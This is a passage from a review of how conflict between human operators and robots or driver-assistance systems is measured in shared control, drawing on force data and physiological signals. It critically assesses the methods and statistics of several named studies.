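No people took part. The "person" is a second automatic controller whose goal never changes. Since the machine already has that goal, it can subtract one goal from the other to get 0.6 and doesn't need to infer a conflict from the inputs. The index would be useful if the person's goal were unknown, but the yielding law would then need an estimate of that goal. Varga and colleagues plan to add uncertainty and to run experiments with people.

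### Learning to recognise conflict

Researchers can train a classifier to detect conflict, rather than write a formula for it, by using recordings of people and robots whose goals are known to match or differ. Dincer, Al-Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Resolving Conflicts in Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, did this for a person and a robot moving an object together. Their classifier separates "harmonious" stretches, in which both aim for the same target, from "conflicting" ones, in which the person changes the direction of movement or the place where the object should stop.

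Al-Saadi and colleagues, from the same group, set out the method in a 2023 study. A person held one end of a 2.5 kg box and a robot arm held the other, with a force sensor at each end. Eight people each moved the box 32 times. The researchers secretly gave the robot its own target, which sometimes matched the person's and sometimes didn't, and told people to head for their own targets regardless. They then used the assigned targets to label each stretch of the recordings as harmony, conflict over direction or conflict over the stopping place.

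The classifier uses quantities calculated from the two partners' forces, rather than the raw forces. The program first adds the two forces, since the box responds to their sum. The part of each force that lies along the sum helps move the box, and the parts at right angles to it cancel out. From this the program calculates how much of each partner's effort is useful, how efficient the pair is and how similar the two forces are. It does the same for the torques, which gives ten quantities in each of three planes, or 30 in all. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then picks one of the three labels. To filter out momentary errors, the robot acts on the most common label among the last 20.

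The classifier was right 88.8% of the time. But the researchers trained it on 24 trials from each person and tested it on the other eight from the same people, so this figure does not show how well it would do with new people. The labels have an advantage over the formulas above because they come from the actual goals, so the classifier can learn that opposing forces sometimes occur in harmony. However, the labels cover only the kinds of disagreement the researchers scripted.

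The robot's behaviour depends on the classifier's label. It starts as a follower, moving wherever the person pushes. Once her push settles on a direction, the robot treats that as the direction of the target and begins to pull the box that way. If the label indicates a conflict, the robot gradually reduces its pull to zero and follows her again. After a conflict over direction, it resumes helping once a new direction emerges.

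Six people tried the robot with this classifier, a passive robot that always followed, and an unyielding robot that kept heading for its original target. With the classifier, they used 43% less force on average than with the passive robot and 31% less than with the unyielding one. They also spent 46% less mechanical power than with the passive robot, but only 5% less than with the unyielding one. The classifier therefore saved people from having to push against the robot, but much of the saving in power came simply from having a robot that helps.

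Dincer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 people and added a robot that detected conflict with hand-written rules, based on the statistical spread of the same kind of force data. This addition was useful because the main argument for a classifier is that the forces are too complicated for such rules. The robot with the classifier gave the best task performance of the four, but participants most liked the passive robot, which left them in charge and did not need to detect conflict.

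### Which of the two is mistaken?

In both box experiments, the person's target was correct by definition because the researchers had assigned it to her. A robot that became the follower at every sign of conflict was therefore always right to do so. Outside the laboratory, yielding to the operator can be a mistake, as when it drains the search robot's battery.

In every automated run of George and colleagues' study, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, so a driver who steered against it was preventing a crash. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) gives the opposite example, taken from work by Muslim and Itoh. A driver starts to overtake without noticing an oncoming vehicle in a blind spot, and the assistance system detects it and steers the other way. The torques on the wheel could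 be identical in the two cases. In the 2022 paper's own simulations, one type of conflict produced the largest sideways error (0.64 m at its peak, compared with 0.25 m without conflict) and another type produced the smallest, so a high level of conflict isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Judging which agent is mistaken requires a standard that comes from neither agent's input. *A Reactive performance-based Shared Control Framework for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (Ruiz-Ruiz, Urdiales and colleagues, 2023) uses such a standard for a robot that holds a person's forearm and helps her trace a path shown on a screen. The framework scores her command and the robot's separately, partly on smoothness and partly on how closely each points along the path. On direction, a command 30 degrees off the path scores 0.59 at the simplest setting, and one at right angles to it scores 0.21. Commands with higher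 scores count more in the final movement.

This works because the person and the robot both had the path in advance and nothing blocked it. If there had been a cup on the path, a person steering around it would have scored badly, and the robot heading straight for it would have scored well.

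## How is conflict measured from the person?

An operator who knowingly overrides a robot can make the same joystick movements as one who doesn't understand why it keeps turning away. To tell them apart, researchers use human-side measures, which are taken from the person's heart, eyes or brain, or from their own account of what happened. Most of these measures were developed in research on workload and stress, which are not the same as conflict.

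### The low-battery experiment

In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) recorded heart rate and gaze during the low-battery conflict described earlier. The participants were thirteen defence staff from the aerospace school in Toulouse, all with experience of operating robots. Each worked from a closed room and controlled a real ground robot outdoors. The target had a short message on each side, and the operator had to bring the robot's camera within 1.5 metres to read them. After the battery warning, the robot headed for base whenever the operator let go of the joystick.

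Participants had already practised this failure in 20 minutes of training, in which the researchers explained four possible failures, told them to let the robot go home at once if the battery ran low, and had them practise each case once. Nine of the thirteen still kept steering back to the target, although they had 50 seconds to notice the failure. All nine said afterwards that the robot had surprised them and that they had not seen the battery warning or the other changes on the screen. The other four quickly noticed the warning and let the robot go home.

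Dehais and colleagues call the behaviour of the nine perseveration, which means persisting with an action or goal after it has stopped making sense.

| During the battery failure | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Share of fixation time on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Areas of the display looked at | 3.1 | 7.75 |
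| People who looked at the battery display | 0 | 4 |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that conflict raises stress and narrows attention, so the operator stops looking at the information that would explain the robot's behaviour.

The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Dehais and colleagues formed the two groups afterwards, based on what people had done. Four people are too few for a statistical comparison, and the researchers did not attempt one. Their significance tests cover only how the nine changed during the mission.

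Even before the warning appeared, the four also had lower heart rates than the nine, spent less time on the video and looked at more of the screen. Perhaps they noticed the warning because they habitually checked the whole display. If so, narrow attention would be a cause of the conflict as well as a result of it.

Part of the gap in heart rate may also be the difference between working and watching, because by the end the four had stopped driving while the nine were still steering a robot that kept leaving. Among the nine, heart rate and time on the video had been rising since before the warning. Without a comparison run in which the battery lasted, it is impossible to tell how much further they would have risen anyway.

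The battery display result is probably the most useful because it supports what the nine said about themselves. They had not weighed the warning and decided to carry on, which their joystick commands alone could not have established. As a difference between the groups, the result is nearly circular, since people who notice a warning have usually looked at it.

### What each signal responds to

| Signal | Usual change as mental work gets harder | Other influences |
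|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises | Physical effort, stress |
| Heart-rate variability | Falls | Breathing, fatigue, other mental states |
| Gaze | Longer fixations, fewer blinks | Where the task requires the person to look, expertise |
| Pupil size | Increases | Light, emotion, age, lack of sleep, caffeine |
| Electrical brain activity | Stronger theta waves at the front, weaker alpha waves further back | Fatigue, interference from eye movements |
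| Blood oxygen at the front of the brain | Rises, but may drop under overload | Practice at the task |

Heart rate responds to both physical and mental demands. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025), which covers 35 studies of people in real or realistic jobs, describes a scale based on workers in the machine industry. The scale counts 10 to 40 beats per minute above rest as a low workload. The average increase for the nine who persisted, 16.8 beats, falls within that range. The scale includes physical labour, so it may understate mental strain in someone sitting at a screen, but an increase of this size is not a distinctive sign of conflict.

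Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, generally falls as mental effort increases. According to *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of experiments with a NASA multitasking exercise, heart-rate variability distinguishes work from rest better than it distinguishes hard work from easier work. One common way of calculating it, which splits the variation into fast and slow rhythms, needs at least five minutes of clean recording, but the whole low-battery mission lasted about four minutes.

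Gaze data are more specific because they include what the person was looking at, but someone can look at a warning without taking it in. A narrow focus can also be appropriate. Most people reading a message through the robot's camera would keep their eyes on the video even if the robot were cooperating perfectly. Some general gaze measures are also inconsistent. In the studies Diarra and colleagues collected, a higher workload made fixations more frequent in some jobs and less frequent in others.

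The pupil reacts within about 100 to 200 milliseconds of the start of mental processing, which makes it attractive for real-time use. But *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* lists many other influences on pupil size, including screen brightness, emotion and lack of sleep. Boredom can shrink the pupil, while frustration and overload can greatly enlarge it.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Most workload measures use the strength of particular rhythms, such as theta (4 to 8 cycles per second) and alpha (8 to 12). The signal closest to conflict is probably the error potential, which *How Can Physiological Computing Benefit Human-Robot Interaction?* (Roy, Drougard and colleagues, 2020) describes as a brief change in voltage after an event the person did not expect. A robot that suddenly drives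 away from the target could well cause one, but so could a robot that does something surprising and welcome. An operator who expects the robot to drive away and resents it might produce none. The software also needs the time of the event to look for the response.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to estimate changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Oxygen at the front of the brain usually rises during harder mental work. But *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026) describes a sudden drop in activity there when demands, such as a very slow connection, overwhelm the operator. A low reading could therefore mean that the task is easy or that the operator can no longer cope.

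None of these signals is specific to conflict, because conflict is a relation between what the person wants and what the machine does. They mainly reflect how hard the person is working and how alarmed she is. Steering a cooperative robot through a narrow doorway might raise her heart rate as much as fighting it over the battery. If she calmly gives up the target, her heart rate might fall even though the robot has blocked her goal.

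Asking the person is more direct. In the experiment by Panagopoulos and colleagues, participants said aloud when they felt a conflict. Asking can interrupt the work, though, and people can report only what they have noticed. The nine in the battery experiment could have reported that the robot was behaving strangely, but not that its battery was low.

### Predicting performance in the firefighting game

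*Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (Chanel, Roy and colleagues, 2020) tested whether several signals together could predict how well a person and a robot would perform. It used the firefighting game from the Toulouse planning studies. Eighteen engineering students each played four missions of up to ten minutes, while the software chose the mode at random every ten seconds.

The researchers recorded three kinds of data:

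- heart rate and heart-rate variability, relative to a minute of rest before each mission
- the number of fixations on each of five parts of the screen, such as the robot's video and the leaky pool that supplies its water
- key presses and mouse clicks for driving the robot and for managing the pool

They divided the 72 missions at the median score and cut the recordings into 3,591 windows of ten seconds. They labelled each window "high score" or "low score" to match its mission, then trained ten kinds of classifier to predict the label, always with the robot's current mode as an input. The table gives the best balanced accuracy for each combination; guessing would achieve 50%.

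| Data used | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Heart, gaze and key presses | 74% |
| Heart and gaze | 72% |
| Heart and key presses | 68% |
| Gaze and key presses | 68% |
| Gaze only | 65% |
| Heart only | 64% |
| Key presses only | 60% |

Each kind of data carried some information, and combining them helped. But even 74% may be too optimistic for a new operator. Each mission supplied about 50 windows, all with the same label. Chanel and colleagues repeatedly trained the classifiers on four fifths of the windows and tested them on the rest, but do not mention keeping each person's or each mission's windows together. If they divided the windows at random, about 40 of each mission's windows would have been in the training data and the rest in the test data. A classifier could then do well by recognising a person's heart rate and gaze habits. The later Toulouse classifiers give some reason to worry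 about this, since they fell to between 50% and 60% on new participants.

The heart data also show the opposite pattern from the battery experiment, where the people who missed the warning had higher heart rates. In the firefighting game, heart rate was significantly higher in the high-scoring missions than in the low-scoring ones. A robot that took control whenever its operator's heart sped up might have helped some of those nine, but in the game it would have tended to interrupt people who were doing well.

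Heart-rate variability normally falls with workload, but here it was higher in missions that people rated as more demanding (a correlation of 0.42). Those missions also tended to have lower scores. Chanel and colleagues suggest that high variability combined with poor performance may indicate that people had disengaged from the task. This is plausible, but if so, a high reading could come from someone who finds the work easy or from someone who has stopped trying.

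Predicting a low score is different from detecting a conflict, because an operator can lose a mission by forgetting to recharge the battery without ever disagreeing with the robot, and a skilled operator can score well despite conflict with the robot. The clearest hint of conflict was that people in low-scoring missions pressed the driving keys more often while the robot was driving itself. Chanel and colleagues interpret this as operators losing track of the mode and persisting with manual control. The mode changed so often, though, that some of those presses may just have been late.

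A good score does not rule out strain either. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) found that task performance and bodily signs of workload diverged when people worked in physical contact with a robot. Operators may maintain their performance by trying harder, until they can no longer do so.

To detect conflict itself, a classifier would need training recordings labelled by whether the person's and the robot's goals were compatible, as in the box-carrying experiments. It would also need recordings without conflict that were just as demanding for the person, because otherwise it would probably learn to detect effort instead.

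### Help that depends on the operator's emotions

As of 2020, Roy and colleagues knew of no test in which a mixed-initiative system for people and robots had used physiological signals to adapt during a mission. The closest work was in other fields. One early system used an EEG measure of engagement to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control, and people performed better and with less workload than when the switches were random. Other systems have also been tested with people, but some recent proposals have not, such as *CLAd-VR* (2025), a virtual-reality trainer for drilling that adapts to the learner's EEG.

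*Affective Shared Autonomy*, from September 2026, describes a robot that offers help when its operator seems to be in a bad state. The operator moves two handles, and two robot arms copy the movements. Software estimates seven states from the operator's face, from optical pulse sensors on the forearms and from the motion of the arms. It adds up the probabilities of four of them:

adverse = fatigued + frustrated + stressed + sad

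If this sum stays above a threshold for one second, the software takes over one arm and moves it toward an object, while the operator keeps control of the other. The handle of the assisted arm moves too, so the operator can feel that the software has taken over. The assistance continues until the movement is finished, something goes wrong or the operator stops it, even if the operator seems to feel better before then.

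One of the three groups worked without help, one received help triggered by the geometry of the task, and one received help triggered by the operator's estimated state. Afterwards, the operators watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt.

| Type of help | Productive | Neutral | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 29.9% | 13.4% |
| Triggered by geometry | 71.4% | 19.6% | 9.0% |
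| Triggered by estimated state | 79.2% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a 39.7% increase in productive (focused or happy) states, compares the third group with the people who had no help. Compared with the geometry group, the increase is only 11%, and adverse states were slightly more common. On the hardest task, putting test tubes in a rack, the group with emotion-triggered help completed the least, averaging 40% compared with 57% with geometry-triggered help and 53% with none. However, this group gave the highest ratings for feeling in control (7.4 out of 10, compared with 6.5 and 5.8).

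These differences probably did not come from reading emotions correctly, since the estimator identified the operator's state correctly only 26% of the time. People were focused for most of the task, so a program that always output "focused" would probably have been right more than half the time. The 26% measures accuracy at identifying individual states, and the software might be better at the simpler decision of whether to help. Still, a group that received the same amount of help at random moments would have been a valuable comparison.

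The experiment also produced some conflicts of its own. The screen displayed a message when assistance began, but people were concentrating so hard on the camera view that they missed it, and minor struggles over control followed. People had missed the battery warning in much the same way fourteen years earlier.

### Robots that respond to workload

In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues at Tufts University used pupil size to decide how two robots should help two people. The four worked together in a simulated space station, where the people marked rock formations on a map and had to keep the station's power tubes working. When a tube was damaged, a person had to switch it off, a robot had to fix it, and a person had to switch it on again.

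Since light affects the pupil more than mental effort does, the researchers first measured each person's response to light. A headset displayed a black screen for ten seconds and then brightened it to white in steps of two seconds. The software fitted a curve to the results, which it used to predict the person's pupil size at any brightness. During the task, it calculated

deviation = measured pupil size − size expected from the light

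The deviation was smoothed, squared and smoothed again. Each person's threshold was the mean of this quantity during a five-minute practice task of increasing difficulty, plus two standard deviations. If the mean were 0.04 mm² and the standard deviation 0.03 mm², the threshold would be 0.10 mm². A steady deviation of 0.35 mm would give about 0.12 mm² when squared, which would count as high workload.

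Squaring removes the sign, so a deviation of −0.35 mm also gives 0.12. A pupil much smaller than expected therefore counts as a sign of high workload too, even though a small pupil can be a sign of boredom.

Every 30 seconds, the software checked whether either person had crossed their threshold at any point in the window. If neither had, the robots patrolled and announced only which wing of the station had a damaged tube. If either had, the robots spent the next 30 seconds in an adaptive mode. In this mode, a robot that found a damaged tube named the exact one, waited beside it and reminded people to switch it off. While waiting, the robot could not spot damage elsewhere.

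Each pair did one ten-minute run with adaptive robots and one without, in varying order.

| Average per run | Non-adaptive robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Final health of the station | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Correct marks on the map | 16.6 | 20.2 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the number of repairs nearly doubled. The map task, which the robots could not do, did not improve significantly.

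The adaptive behaviour was clearly useful, but the experiment doesn't show that the pupil measurements were. The robots spent 80% of their time in adaptive mode. If the two people triggered it equally often and independently, each would have been over their threshold in about 55% of the checks, which is too often to pick out exceptional moments. Robots that always named the tube and waited beside it might have done just as well. Aygun and colleagues argue that such robots would have done worse because they would have missed damage in the other wings. That is a reasonable prediction, and a third run could easily have tested it.

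The results also come from only 13 of the 24 pairs. Technical problems ruled out eight, and the researchers excluded three more because nobody in them crossed the threshold. Although the researchers call the team mixed-initiative, the measurements changed what help the robots gave, not who had control. An unnecessary transfer of control can start a conflict, which is worse than the nuisance of an unnecessary reminder.

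### Calibration, delay, movement and privacy

The Tufts system needed a practice task to set each person's threshold, and the researchers repeated the light calibration before every ten-minute run. EEG systems may also need frequent recalibration. Roy and colleagues add that classifiers tend to lose accuracy with a new person, session or task. In a rescue, all three may change at once, and there may be no time for a practice run.

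Delay is a problem because a cycle of overrides may last only several seconds. Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* that EEG analyses of the strength of brain rhythms typically use 30-second windows, though some use three-second ones. The blood-oxygen response that fNIRS detects peaks five to six seconds after a brief event. Shorter windows reduce the delay but contain less data. At 75 beats per minute, the ten-second windows in the firefighting game contain only 12 or 13 heartbeats for calculating heart-rate variability.

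Movement interferes with several sensors. Eye movements produce large voltages that can mask the EEG signal. Skin conductance, another measure of arousal, requires electrodes on the hands, where they can hamper someone using a joystick and pick up false signals as she moves. fNIRS is less affected by movement, and a camera-based eye tracker leaves the hands free, but the tracker loses the pupil at every blink. The Tufts software fills those gaps by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side.

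This lack of specificity makes privacy harder to protect. A pupil recording made to detect workload may also show signs of poor sleep, alcohol use or a mental-health condition. An operator can't control her pupils the way she controls a joystick, and an employer might be interested in more than whether she needs help. *Affective Shared Autonomy* describes plans to make its dataset public, including the facial and physiological data. This would help others check the estimator, but it would also release sensitive information about 30 people.

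How much data a system needs to keep depends on its design. The Tufts robots need only a yes or no about each person every 30 seconds, so a system like theirs could delete the pupil recordings almost immediately. There is a reason to store the recordings if the software keeps learning from each operator.

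## Do the human and machine measures agree?

Commands and forces are easier to record than heart rate or brain activity, and less personal. If they also showed how a person experiences a conflict, a designer could leave out the electrodes and cameras. To test whether they do, researchers have to record both kinds of data together, and the result can depend on how the two are compared.

### Across people, across trials and moment by moment

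A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It ranges from 1, when they move together perfectly, through 0, when they have no straight-line relationship, to −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises.

Suppose three operators each do three runs with a robot and rate their annoyance from 0 to 10 after each run:

| Operator | Overrides in each run | Annoyance after each run | Average overrides | Average annoyance |
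|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 2 |

For each operator, every extra override goes with one more point of annoyance, so the correlation across her runs is 1. Across the three operators' averages, it is −1. Perhaps C overrides out of habit and hardly minds, while A overrides only when something is badly wrong. If a researcher pools all nine runs without separating them by operator, the correlation is −0.8.

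Measures that agree across runs may not agree from moment to moment. Suppose all the overrides in a 40-second run happen in the first ten seconds, and the operator's heart rate rises only in the next ten, in proportion to the number of overrides. Over several runs, total overrides and total heart response correlate perfectly. Within a run, comparing the two in ten-second windows gives a correlation of −0.33, because each is high while the other is flat. Shifting the heart data ten seconds earlier raises the correlation to 1.

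The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the measure will be used. A correlation across people might help identify operators who need more training. A researcher comparing two designs needs measures that agree across trials. Software meant to step in when an operator struggles needs measures that agree from moment to moment for that operator. In the low-battery experiment, the difference in heart rate between people who persisted and those who didn't is evidence only about differences across people.

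### Drivers and a car that misses a motorcyclist

George and colleagues compared steering data with drivers' ratings, trial by trial. The 24 drivers wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. They had no pedals, and the car kept to 50 km/h. They had to pass nine slower vehicles on a two-lane road by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming cars.

After one manual trial, each driver did eight automated trials in random order, four with shared steering and four with traded steering. In every automated trial, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him. The researchers had told the drivers that the system was still in development and that they had to intervene if it behaved unsafely.

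After each automated trial, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These covered whether the drivers had enough control, understood the automated vehicle's (AV's) behaviour, were working toward the same goal as the AV, felt responsible, felt safe and trusted the AV, and whether the AV understood their intentions.

The researchers also calculated nine behavioural measures for each trial:

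- torque conflict and the number of takeovers
- reaction time to the failure, and the shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist
- maximum steering torque, and how often the driver reversed the direction of steering
- jerk, which is how abruptly the car's acceleration changed
- deviation from the car's planned path, and time spent in the opposite lane

### The linear mixed model

Some drivers give high ratings to everything, so a simple correlation over all 192 automated trials would mix up differences between drivers with differences between trials. The researchers dealt with this by fitting a linear mixed model to each of the seven ratings:

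rating = overall level + driver's offset + b₁ · conflict + b₂ · takeovers + … + effect of the control mode + error

Each driver has a separate offset, so one person's ratings can be two points higher than another's throughout. The slopes, b₁, b₂ and so on, are the same for everyone. The model is "mixed" because it combines these fixed slopes with offsets that vary from person to person. For the three operators in the first example, the estimated slope would be one point of annoyance per override.

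Each slope estimates how the rating changes when one measure rises and the others stay the same. George and colleagues had predicted the direction of 15 of these slopes in advance:

| Rating | Measures predicted to matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient control | Reaction time, maximum torque, steering reversals, jerk, time to collision | None supported; reaction time significant in the opposite direction |
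| AV understood me | Torque conflict, takeovers | Torque conflict supported |
| I understood AV | Torque conflict, steering reversals | None supported |
| Working together | Torque conflict, maximum torque, steering reversals, takeovers | None supported |
| Responsible | Takeovers, path deviation | None supported |

The data supported one of the 15 predictions, contradicted another and left 13 undecided. One of the undecided results probably contains a misprint. The slope for takeovers and responsibility is 0.182 with a p-value of 0.900, but slopes of about that size elsewhere in the table have p-values below 0.2. Correcting either number would probably leave the result non-significant.

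The supported prediction was that ratings for "AV understood me" would be lower when there was more torque conflict (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). β is the slope, and p is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship. The behavioural measures are in standard deviations, so ratings were about 0.34 lower for each additional standard deviation of conflict. That is a moderate effect if the ratings are also in standard deviations, and a small one if they are in points on the ten-point scale.

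The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. With 15 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 54% even if none of the measures are related. A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/15, or about 0.003. The conflict result meets that threshold, but the reaction-time result (p = 0.014) does not.

The drivers' written answers at the end of the experiment also support the conflict result, since some gave strong steering resistance as a reason for feeling misunderstood. But the car followed a recorded path and never adapted, so the rating of feeling understood probably reflects how well that path suited the driver. Torque conflict reflects how hard the driver pushed against the same path, so it would be surprising if the two were unrelated. The same conflict measure did not significantly predict whether drivers felt they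 were working together with the car.

### Slow reactions and a feeling of control

Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure in a trial tended to report more control in that trial (β = 0.24). Complacency could explain this, because a driver who feels in control may watch less carefully. George and colleagues doubt this explanation because drivers both reacted faster and reported more control under shared steering than under traded steering.

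That comparison doesn't rule out complacency. The model already adjusts for control mode, so the slope mainly describes differences between trials in the same mode. Shared steering could speed up everyone's reactions and give everyone more control, even if the more confident drivers within each mode still reacted later. The three operators show the same pattern, in which the relationship within each group is the opposite of the one between groups.

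The researchers also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control. The way they timed reactions may matter too. Under shared steering, they counted a reaction as starting when the opposing torques passed the threshold for conflict, so they might have recorded a late reaction, or none, for a driver who steered gently around the motorcyclist.

### Exploratory results

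George and colleagues also looked at relationships they had not predicted, and refitted the models separately for each control mode. They present these results as ideas for future experiments. Under shared steering, more torque conflict was associated with higher ratings for sufficient control (β = 0.39, p = 0.01). Under traded steering, it was associated with lower ratings for responsibility (β = −0.27, p = 0.03).

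Comparing seven ratings with nine measures in three sets of trials (both modes together, then each alone) gives 189 slopes, of which 174 were not among the original predictions. About nine of these 174 would reach p < 0.05 by chance, and the paper reports about a dozen that did, so most could be false positives. The text describes one of these as a positive relationship between time to collision and feeling understood, but the printed slope is negative.

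The positive link between conflict and control is still worth testing again because it is plausible. A driver who pushes against the motor and sees the car respond has just seen that she can control it. She may also feel that the system's steering doesn't reflect what she wants. If both are true, the same torque reading should go with a high rating for control and a low rating for how well the system matches her intent, and asking whether conflict "agrees with the driver's experience" is too vague to answer.

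### What the model can't separate

The conflict measure is averaged over the whole drive, but the failure lasted for only part of it. If a driver's rating depends mostly on the few seconds when the car headed for the motorcyclist, it will correlate only weakly with an average that includes every other overtaking manoeuvre. George and colleagues suspect something similar and recommend looking at individual events.

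Several of the measures also overlap. Under shared steering, the takeover count and the reaction time both depend on the conflict signal. When a model includes several closely related measures, the data provide little information about how much each one contributes. With torque conflict held constant, takeovers had almost no slope for "AV understood me" (−0.02), but they might have predicted the rating reasonably well on their own.

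The slopes have another weakness as evidence about individual drivers. The offsets remove differences in how people use the scale, but the conflict values still include each driver's habitual level of pushing. The slopes therefore mix comparisons within and between drivers, probably with more weight on those within drivers. The model also assumes that conflict bothers everyone equally. If it doesn't, the p-values understate the uncertainty.

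The drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. With so few drivers, the 13 undecided predictions are weak evidence that the relationships don't exist. The driver was right in every failure, so the study can't show how drivers rate a car that resists them for a good reason.

### Air hockey with a guiding hand

In *Optimal Action-based or User Prediction-based Haptic Guidance*, Moon and Seo (2021) had 20 people play virtual air hockey with a handle that could push their hand. One kind of guidance pushed toward the best move, which software had learned by playing against itself. Another pushed toward the move it predicted the player would make. A third combined them and became weaker when the two pointed in different directions.

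The study measured disagreement as the part of the guiding force that acts against the hand's movement. If the handle pushes left with 2 newtons and the hand moves right, the disagreement is 2 newtons. If the hand moves left or stays still, the disagreement is zero. After each game, the players rated the guidance from 1 to 7 for helpfulness, naturalness, controllability and comfort.

The players tried nine conditions in all, including no guidance and simpler versions of each kind. Some of the comparisons came out like this:

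| Comparison | Disagreement | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Best move, with and without weakening the force when the software was unsure | Lower with weakening | No significant difference |
| Predicted move, basic and improved versions | Lower with the improved version | Improved version more natural, controllable and comfortable |
| Best move and predicted move | No significant difference | Predicted move more natural, controllable and comfortable |
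| Best move and combination | Lower with the combination | Combination more natural, controllable and comfortable |
| Predicted move and combination | Lower with the combination | No significant difference |

In two of the five comparisons, less disagreement came with better ratings. In the other three, only one of the two changed. All five compare averages, so they can't show whether the players who struggled most with a given kind of guidance also disliked it most.

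Part of the mismatch probably comes from the formula for disagreement. Players complained that the best-move guidance kept following the puck when they wanted to wait. The formula gave zero disagreement whether a player let the handle pull her hand along or held still against it, so the guidance could annoy her without affecting the measure.

Like the conflict energy in *SoftNash*, this measure falls whenever the guidance is weaker. In the combined version, the check on whether the two directions matched roughly halved the force on average. If the players were already comfortable with the stronger force of the predicted-move guidance, they may have had no reason to rate the combined version higher.

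### Trust and understanding in a shared robot

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) uses the experiment on practice effects, in which only the operator could switch control in one group of ten, and another group had EMICS. After each of the five runs, the operators rated their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves and "shared understanding", which combined how well they thought they understood the robot's intentions and how well they thought it understood theirs.

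The researchers averaged each person's results over the five runs before calculating correlations, so the correlations describe differences between people. In the EMICS group, operators who reported more shared understanding tended to switch the level of autonomy less often (correlation of −0.66) and finish faster (−0.72 with completion time). Neither trust in the robot nor self-trust correlated with any of the performance or switching measures.

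The correlation with switching fits the idea that operators who understand the software have less reason to overrule it. But switches are not the same as conflicts, and a skilled robot driver might finish quickly, switch rarely and feel that she understands the software. With ten people, a correlation of −0.66 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to −0.9.

Across both groups, the ratings and other measures allowed about 50 correlations. Four were significant, and two or three would be expected by chance.

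In the EMICS group, ratings of shared understanding also rose, from 4.15 out of 5 after the first run to 4.8 after the fifth, while operators became faster and switched less. Practice could have improved both the ratings and the performance, so this apparent agreement across trials doesn't establish a direct connection between them. A test would check whether ratings were also unusually low for runs with unusually many switches, given the operator and the stage of practice.

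The study also measured locus of control, a personality trait that is more internal the more people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. With operator-only switching, people with a more internal locus trusted the robot less (correlation −0.67). With EMICS there was no such correlation, and the trait did not predict how often people switched in either group. All 20 participants had average or highly internal scores, so there was little variation with which to detect a correlation.

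A trait like this could still distort comparisons between people. Chiou and colleagues cite a shared-control experiment in which operators with a highly internal locus of control issued the most commands and had a high percentage of command conflicts. If such people resist any robot, a high conflict count may reflect their personality more than their experience of that run.

### Recording the body and the forces together

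In *Beyond Task Performance*, Kille, Robens and colleagues (2025) attached a cordless drill to a robot arm and had people drill rows of holes with four levels of assistance. They recorded grip force and heart activity and asked about "sense of agency", the feeling of being the one who controls an action. Among the 26 people with usable data, grip force correlated with agency only when the researchers ranked each person's values relative to that person's other values. Even then, the correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The results for heart-rate variability were inconclusive.

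Grip force was only weakly related to agency, and people also grip harder to hold a drill steady, so Kille and colleagues' suggestion that it might serve as a real-time indicator of agency seems optimistic. The more useful result may be that performance and experience diverged. The drilling angle became more accurate as assistance increased, but "flow", a feeling of smooth absorption in the task, was highest with light assistance (5.2 out of 7) and fell to 4.4 with the firmest. A robot that judged its user's satisfaction by accuracy would therefore have given her too much help.

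*Neuroadaptation in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (Singh, Liu and Lin, 2023) addresses the moment-by-moment question more closely. People moved a robot arm by hand while EEG software checked for "cognitive conflict", a mismatch between what a person expected the arm to do and what it did. The software classified each 1.2-second stretch of EEG as no conflict, slow conflict or sudden conflict, and a learning algorithm used the result to adjust how strongly the arm resisted movement.

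Fourteen people took part, and 12 had usable EEG data. The forces they applied and some of their brain rhythms changed over the 15-minute session, but the researchers tested the two separately. The two may be related only because practice or fatigue affected both. The tests on force also treat thousands of readings from only 14 people as independent, which makes the changes look more certain than they are.

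The data would allow a better test, because the researchers recorded force and brain activity on a common clock. For each person, they could check whether sudden opposing forces come just before the EEG signs of conflict. The index by Varga and colleagues could also serve as the machine measure in this comparison.

### The same problem in workload research

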